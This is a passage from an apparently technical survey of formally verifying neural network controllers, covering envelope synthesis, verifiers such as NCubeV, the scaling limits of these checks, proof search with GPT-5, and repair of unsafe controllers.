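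- In the simulator that produced the training data, $V$ depends on the patient's age and weight. Both are inputs of the network, so including this in the condition would make it nonlinear. The verified condition treats $V$ as a constant.
- Marabou can't process strict inequalities, and negating "at most" produces one. The final specification therefore states its conditions strictly, so that their negations are not strict.

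The last workaround causes a problem at the edge, as in the toy car and the cruise control. At the limit, the only safe dose is zero, but the strict version requires the network to output a positive number. *Vancomycert* therefore treats the top 1% of concentrations separately. There, the network must output less than a small threshold, and anything below it counts as no dose.

NCubeV accepts polynomial conditions, so it could in principle check a version in which $V$ varies with weight. The network's hidden layers have 192 neurons, fewer than those of the aircraft networks. Without polynomial conditions, the approach depends on finding a linear condition that is strong enough. The cruise control has no exact linear condition, because its monitor contains the square of the new velocity.

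Rocq can express far more mathematics than KeYmaera X, but its users have to build the argument themselves. The dosing proof relies on an explicit solution of the differential equations and on each dose having a single peak. KeYmaera X has rules for proving invariants even when no explicit solution exists. VerSAILLE then derives the network's condition from the finished proof, whereas the dosing team had to find the condition themselves.

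The dosing study's proof is stronger in one respect, because Rocq checks the argument that the network's condition guarantees safety for unlimited time, whereas VerSAILLE's general theorem has only a proof on paper. The weakest step is Marabou's result, which Vehicle passes to Rocq as an axiom without a certificate. If a bug in Marabou or the translation produces a wrong result, the Rocq proof will rest on a false axiom.

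## How far has the approach scaled, and what limits it?

The aircraft networks are the largest in the 2024 study. Each has 270 ReLU neurons and, when the intruder flies level, three inputs that vary. Their queries contain up to 112 distinct comparisons. Teuber and colleagues considered this the frontier for checks that cover a network's whole input space. They cite about 100 ReLU neurons for such checks outside control applications, and 30 neurons for related methods whose guarantees have no time limit.

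These figures date from 2024 and depend on what counts as related. The figure of 30 excludes Julian and Kochenderfer's unlimited-time proof from 2019, whose aircraft networks had 125 neurons each. NCubeV has since handled a larger network, the first highway network, which dates from 2025 and has 512 neurons. It listed all the network's counterexample regions for the two-car case in 3.6 hours.

Some verifiers handle hundreds of thousands of ReLU neurons, but they check a much narrower property, local robustness, which means that small changes to one particular input don't change the network's answer. Over such a small range of inputs, most neurons are always on or always off, so the verifier rarely has to consider both cases. For example, the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(p - 4)$ needs two cases if $p$ can be anything from 0 to 100, but only one if $p$ lies between 9.9 and 10.1.

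Covering the whole input space with small neighbourhoods is rarely practical. If each neighbourhood spans a five-hundredth of the range of every input, the cruise control, with two inputs, would need 250,000 of them, and a controller with four inputs would need 62.5 billion.

### More neurons, more pieces

NCubeV may have to examine every linear piece of a network that could contain a violation. For a network with a single layer of $N$ neurons and $I$ inputs, the largest possible number of pieces is

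$$\sum_{i=0}^{I} \binom{N}{i}.$$

With 256 neurons, this gives 32,897 pieces for two inputs, about 2.8 million for three and about $3 \times 10^{17}$ for ten. Doubling the number of neurons roughly quadruples the count for two inputs but multiplies it by more than a thousand for ten. Deeper networks can have even more pieces.

The number of neurons alone is a poor predictor of how long verification takes. The four-layer cruise-control network has 256 neurons, almost as many as an aircraft network, but NCubeV checked it in minutes and needed hours for most of the aircraft networks. The aircraft networks have an extra input, and their queries split into thousands of linear queries instead of 20.

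A faster network verifier in place of nnenum would help with this limit, but not with the exact arithmetic check that follows.

### Why camera images are out of reach

The exact check works on polynomials in the network's inputs, and its worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the number of inputs. The polynomials' degree also matters. A quadratic polynomial has up to 6 coefficients with two inputs and 66 with ten, and a polynomial of degree four in ten inputs has up to 1,001. Solving time can grow far faster than these counts.

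The airship study already ran into this limit, because Z3 could not settle every region in the time allowed.

A network that takes a small greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 inputs, and a single quadratic condition on them could have over 8 million coefficients. Even with an unlimited solver, the invariant would be hard to apply to images, because it is a condition on the gap and the closing speed, and nobody has a formula for identifying the images that show a car 5 metres ahead.

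One workaround would be to use two networks. The first would estimate the gap and the speed from the image, and the second, much smaller network would choose the command. NCubeV could then check the second network with the robust version of the test. Somebody would still have to prove a bound on the first network's errors, which is itself a hard verification problem.

### Computing an envelope instead of inventing one

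The approach cannot be used at all until someone has proved a control envelope for the system, and both designing the envelope and proving it take an expert. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) automates much of this work for systems with a fixed list of actions.

The user writes a model with blanks in it. In the main example, a train at position $p$ with speed $v$ must stop before point $e$, because the track beyond may be occupied. The train can accelerate at $A$ or brake at $B$, and its controller acts at least once every $T$ seconds. The user supplies all this but leaves blank where the train may start and when it may use each action.

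The best possible starting condition comes from a game. In every round the controller picks an action, and the environment decides how long the action lasts and whether another round follows. In differential game logic, the condition is

$$\big[\big((a := A \,\cap\, a := -B);\; \mathit{plant}\big)^\ast\big]\; e - p > 0,$$

where $\cap$ gives the choice to the controller. The formula is true in exactly those states from which a perfect controller can keep the train safe forever. It can't go into a network query, though, because evaluating it means solving a game with any number of rounds. CESAR therefore replaces it with a simpler game:

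1. It allows the controller only to brake. This makes the game harder for the controller, so every state from which it still wins is safe. The only risk is that some safe states get lost.
2. It removes the loop. A train that is already braking and chooses to brake again simply continues, so any number of rounds is the same as one long stretch of braking.
3. It solves the differential equation for braking, which gives the starting condition $e - p > v^2/(2B)$. This condition is also the invariant.
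4. It works out when one round of acceleration preserves the invariant. The result is

$$e - p \;>\; vT + \tfrac12 AT^2 + \frac{(v + AT)^2}{2B}.$$

Braking is always allowed inside the invariant. In an invented example, the train travels at 20 m/s, with $A = B = 0.5$ m/s² and $T = 2$ seconds. It needs 400 metres to stop and may accelerate only if it has more than 482 metres left.

In this example, the first step loses no safe states. Kabra and colleagues give a general way to prove such claims by comparing two copies of the system, one that always brakes and one that can take any actions. If the braking train never ends up with a smaller margin than the other, then braking keeps the train safe whenever any other strategy would.

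A single action isn't always enough to keep the system safe. In another example, a robot can move only left or down, at constant speed $V$, through a corridor of width $2R$ with a corner. Moving down is safe forever in the vertical part, but in the horizontal part the robot has to go left first and switch at the corner. CESAR handles this by letting the controller change its action once before it settles. It finds that the horizontal part is controllable only if $VT < 2R$, because otherwise the robot might pass the opening between two decisions. Allowing a second change adds no controllable states, which proves that no larger finite number of changes would add any.

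CESAR solved all eight of its benchmarks in 14 to 49 seconds each, and KeYmaera X then proved every result correct. Six of the eight envelopes are as permissive as possible, although Kabra and colleagues ran the tests for this by hand. The other two benchmarks have differential equations without a usable solution, so CESAR had to approximate.

The main obstacle is quantifier elimination, the algebraic step that turns a condition about all future times into a formula without quantifiers. Its complexity is doubly exponential, and its output can be needlessly long. Simplifying the intermediate formulas cut the time for one benchmark from more than 20 minutes to 26 seconds.

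The fixed list of actions is a drawback for VerSAILLE. The train's envelope permits only the commands $A$ and $-B$, so a network that brakes at half force fails the check, however much room it has. The envelope suits a network that scores the two commands and picks one, but not a network that outputs an acceleration.

### From fixed actions to games

*Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025), the successor to CESAR, removes this restriction. It lets the controller choose from a continuous range and lets the environment make its own choices, such as when another car brakes. The tool attaches a condition to every step of the program, describing states from which the controller can still win. It computes these conditions backwards from the goal. To handle loops, it guesses an invariant and then checks it.

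The tool solved five new problems in 21 to 233 seconds. CESAR and NYCS, an older tool for hybrid games, solved none of them. In one problem, a car must keep its distance from a car ahead that may brake suddenly, as in the highway study, which used a hand-built envelope. The tool solved this problem in 91 seconds. In another, a surgical robot's damping factor can be any non-negative number, so the envelope has to describe a range of commands.

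The new tool's greater generality makes some problems harder to solve. On 25 randomly generated quadcopter problems, it found 17 envelopes and timed out on the other eight after 20 minutes each, while NYCS solved all 25. NYCS needs a number for every constant, but the new tool can leave constants such as $A$, $B$ and $T$ as symbols, so one result covers every train with the same equations. Kabra and colleagues chose examples with fairly simple motion to avoid the algebra bottleneck, so the five successes don't show how well the tool handles complicated dynamics.

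### Letting a numerical tool propose the envelope

Reachability tools avoid this algebra by computing numerically. They handle more state variables than quantifier elimination can, but their results depend on floating-point arithmetic and unverified code. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* therefore uses a numerical tool only to propose an envelope, and gives rules that KeYmaera X can use to prove the envelope correct.

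The envelope is a zonotope, a set of the form $c + G\lambda$ with every entry of $\lambda$ between −1 and 1. It contains pairs of states and commands. KeYmaera X bounds the motion over one sampling period with a Taylor model whose error bounds it can prove. What remains is to show that one zonotope $c + G\lambda$ lies inside another, $b + H\lambda$. General algebra is too slow for this, but a matrix $\Gamma$ and a vector $\beta$ settle the question if

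$$H\Gamma = G, \qquad b - c = H\beta, \qquad \|(\Gamma, \beta)\|_\infty \le 1.$$

In a one-dimensional example, the first interval runs from 1 to 3, with $c = 2$ and $G = 1$, and the second runs from 0 to 5, with $b = H = 2.5$. The numbers $\Gamma = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.2$ satisfy both equations and add up to 0.6, so the first interval lies inside the second. A fast floating-point program can find such numbers, and checking them takes a few multiplications. A version with a small tolerance accounts for rounding errors.

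The two worked examples are a point mass on a line and a jet-engine model, each with two state variables. Both end with a visual check of containment in a plot, although a rule for proving it formally was available. The point-mass example allows disturbances that change the velocity by up to 0.1 m/s every second, but the printed error bound for the velocity allows for only a hundred-thousandth of that, so the Taylor model seems to leave the disturbances out. The proof rules are the main contribution so far, and a complete machine-checked envelope produced this way would be a useful next test.

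Zonotopes would also suit a network verifier because they have flat sides. Requiring the network's command to lie in the envelope is then a linear condition, so Mosaic's techniques for handling polynomials would be unnecessary. A zonotope built from 20 directions has at most 380 sides with three variables, but it can have over 300,000 with ten.

### Proof search with a language model

Some systems are too hard for all these tools, and an expert has to guide KeYmaera X by hand. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) gave this job to OpenAI's GPT-5. The model analyses the problem, then writes a proof script, which KeYmaera X runs. If the script fails, the model summarises what went wrong and tries again. KeYmaera X still checks every step, so a wrong guess wastes time and money but doesn't lead to a false proof.

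The five test problems include a train with air brakes and a reactor coolant system whose manual proof took an expert three days.

| Task | Existing automation | Reduced version | Full version | Budget per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a given model safe | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 (no summaries) | 5 of 5 | $24 |
| Find a control strategy and prove it | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 (no recovery from failed steps) | 4 of 5 | $10 |

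One of the problems shows what kind of insight the model had to supply. A forest department must keep a population of prey $x$ and predators $y$ above given minimums. It can add animals, but never knows when it will next be able to. Between those moments the populations follow

$$x' = ax - bxy, \qquad y' = dxy - gy.$$

The populations stop changing at $x = g/d$ and $y = a/b$. If the department adds exactly enough animals to reach that point, it can wait for any length of time. GPT-5 found this strategy and turned it into a 49-line proof.

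Five problems are a small sample, and the authors picked them. The results are still encouraging, since each proof cost about $6 to $16 in model calls. But a proved strategy isn't always a useful envelope. In the forest example, the strategy the user asked for allows only one command in each state, so a network would have to output exactly $g/d - x$ and $a/b - y$ to pass the check.

### Narrow and wide envelopes

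Widening an envelope lets more networks pass, but it usually makes the formula harder to check. The cruise control shows both effects. Suppose its envelope allowed only full braking and zero acceleration. Its monitor would be

$$a^+ = B \;\;\lor\;\; (a^+ = 0 \,\land\, C_0),$$

and expanding the query would give 6 conjunctions. The only polynomial conditions would concern the gap and the velocity, with no products that involve the network's output. Allowing any other acceleration brings in such products and raises the number of conjunctions to 24. In return, networks that brake gently can pass.

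CESAR's corridor has the same trade-off. Letting the robot change direction once adds an "or" to the invariant, and each further change can add another. A designer who knows what kind of network to expect can save work by leaving actions the network will never use out of the envelope. If the network chooses among three fixed commands, for instance, the envelope only needs those three.

### The shortage of safe networks

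In 2024, Teuber and colleagues named a different bottleneck for further case studies, the small number of neural controllers that are safe for unlimited time. Their results support this, since the only networks they report as safe without retraining are two of the aircraft networks.

Mitsch sketches a development process that would address this, but reports no experiments. The process combines envelope synthesis and monitor-based rewards with a network verifier, whose counterexamples guide the next round of training.

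Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, tested several ways to repair a controller after a failed check. Their own method, ReachECO, is for controllers that divide the state space into a finite grid and give one fixed command per cell. Their controllers were logic circuits that can be trained by gradient descent.

ReachECO follows all reachable states forward, one decision at a time. When a command would lead to a collision, it looks for a safe alternative in that cell. Often there is none because the mistake was in an earlier command. It then goes back one decision and looks for a command that stays safe for two steps, then for three, and so on. A solver combines these repairs so that each cell has a single command, as close to the original as it can find. If the set of reachable states stops growing, the guarantee has no time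 limit.

The main test was cruise control, with gaps of up to 100. In a "losing state", no command can prevent a collision.

| Repair method | Losing states given? | Certified safe? | Mean time | Share of controller changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | yes | yes | 2 s | 8.2% |
| ReachECO | no | yes | 19 s | 12.6% |
| NCubeV with fine-tuning | yes | yes | 1,760 s | 47.8% |
| NCubeV with REASSURE patches | yes | not possible | 88 s | 1.2% |
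| STLGym, more training only | no | no | 47 s | 41.4% |

The times aren't a fair way to rank the methods, because ReachECO repaired grid controllers and ran its reachability analysis on a graphics processor, whereas NCubeV worked on ReLU networks. The network with the REASSURE patches was also safer to begin with.

The third row matters most for VerSAILLE. Kresse and colleagues trained networks from five different random starts and fine-tuned them on the regions that NCubeV reported, repeating this until the networks passed. The successful retraining in 2024 was therefore not luck. However, the test used the same two-input problem, and the method changed nearly half of the controller's behaviour to remove faults in a much smaller part of it.

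REASSURE avoids such side effects by adding a small correction network for each unsafe region. The patched network has a structure that NCubeV doesn't accept, so Kresse and colleagues couldn't certify it. Extending NCubeV to such networks looks worthwhile, because REASSURE's patches changed the controller the least.

ReachECO doesn't need a proved envelope, so it suits systems that have none. But it runs much faster with one, because a good invariant excludes exactly the losing states. For gaps of up to 30, knowing those states in advance cut the average time from 29 seconds to 3.

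Kresse and colleagues also repaired a controller for a car moving in two dimensions. It had shown no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 simulated runs, but reachability analysis couldn't certify it. After they changed 39 cells, which took 42 seconds, the analysis certified the controller. They can't say whether those cells were dangerous or whether the analysis was too coarse to show that they were safe. All their test systems have few state variables, and they call higher-dimensional systems the most important remaining challenge.
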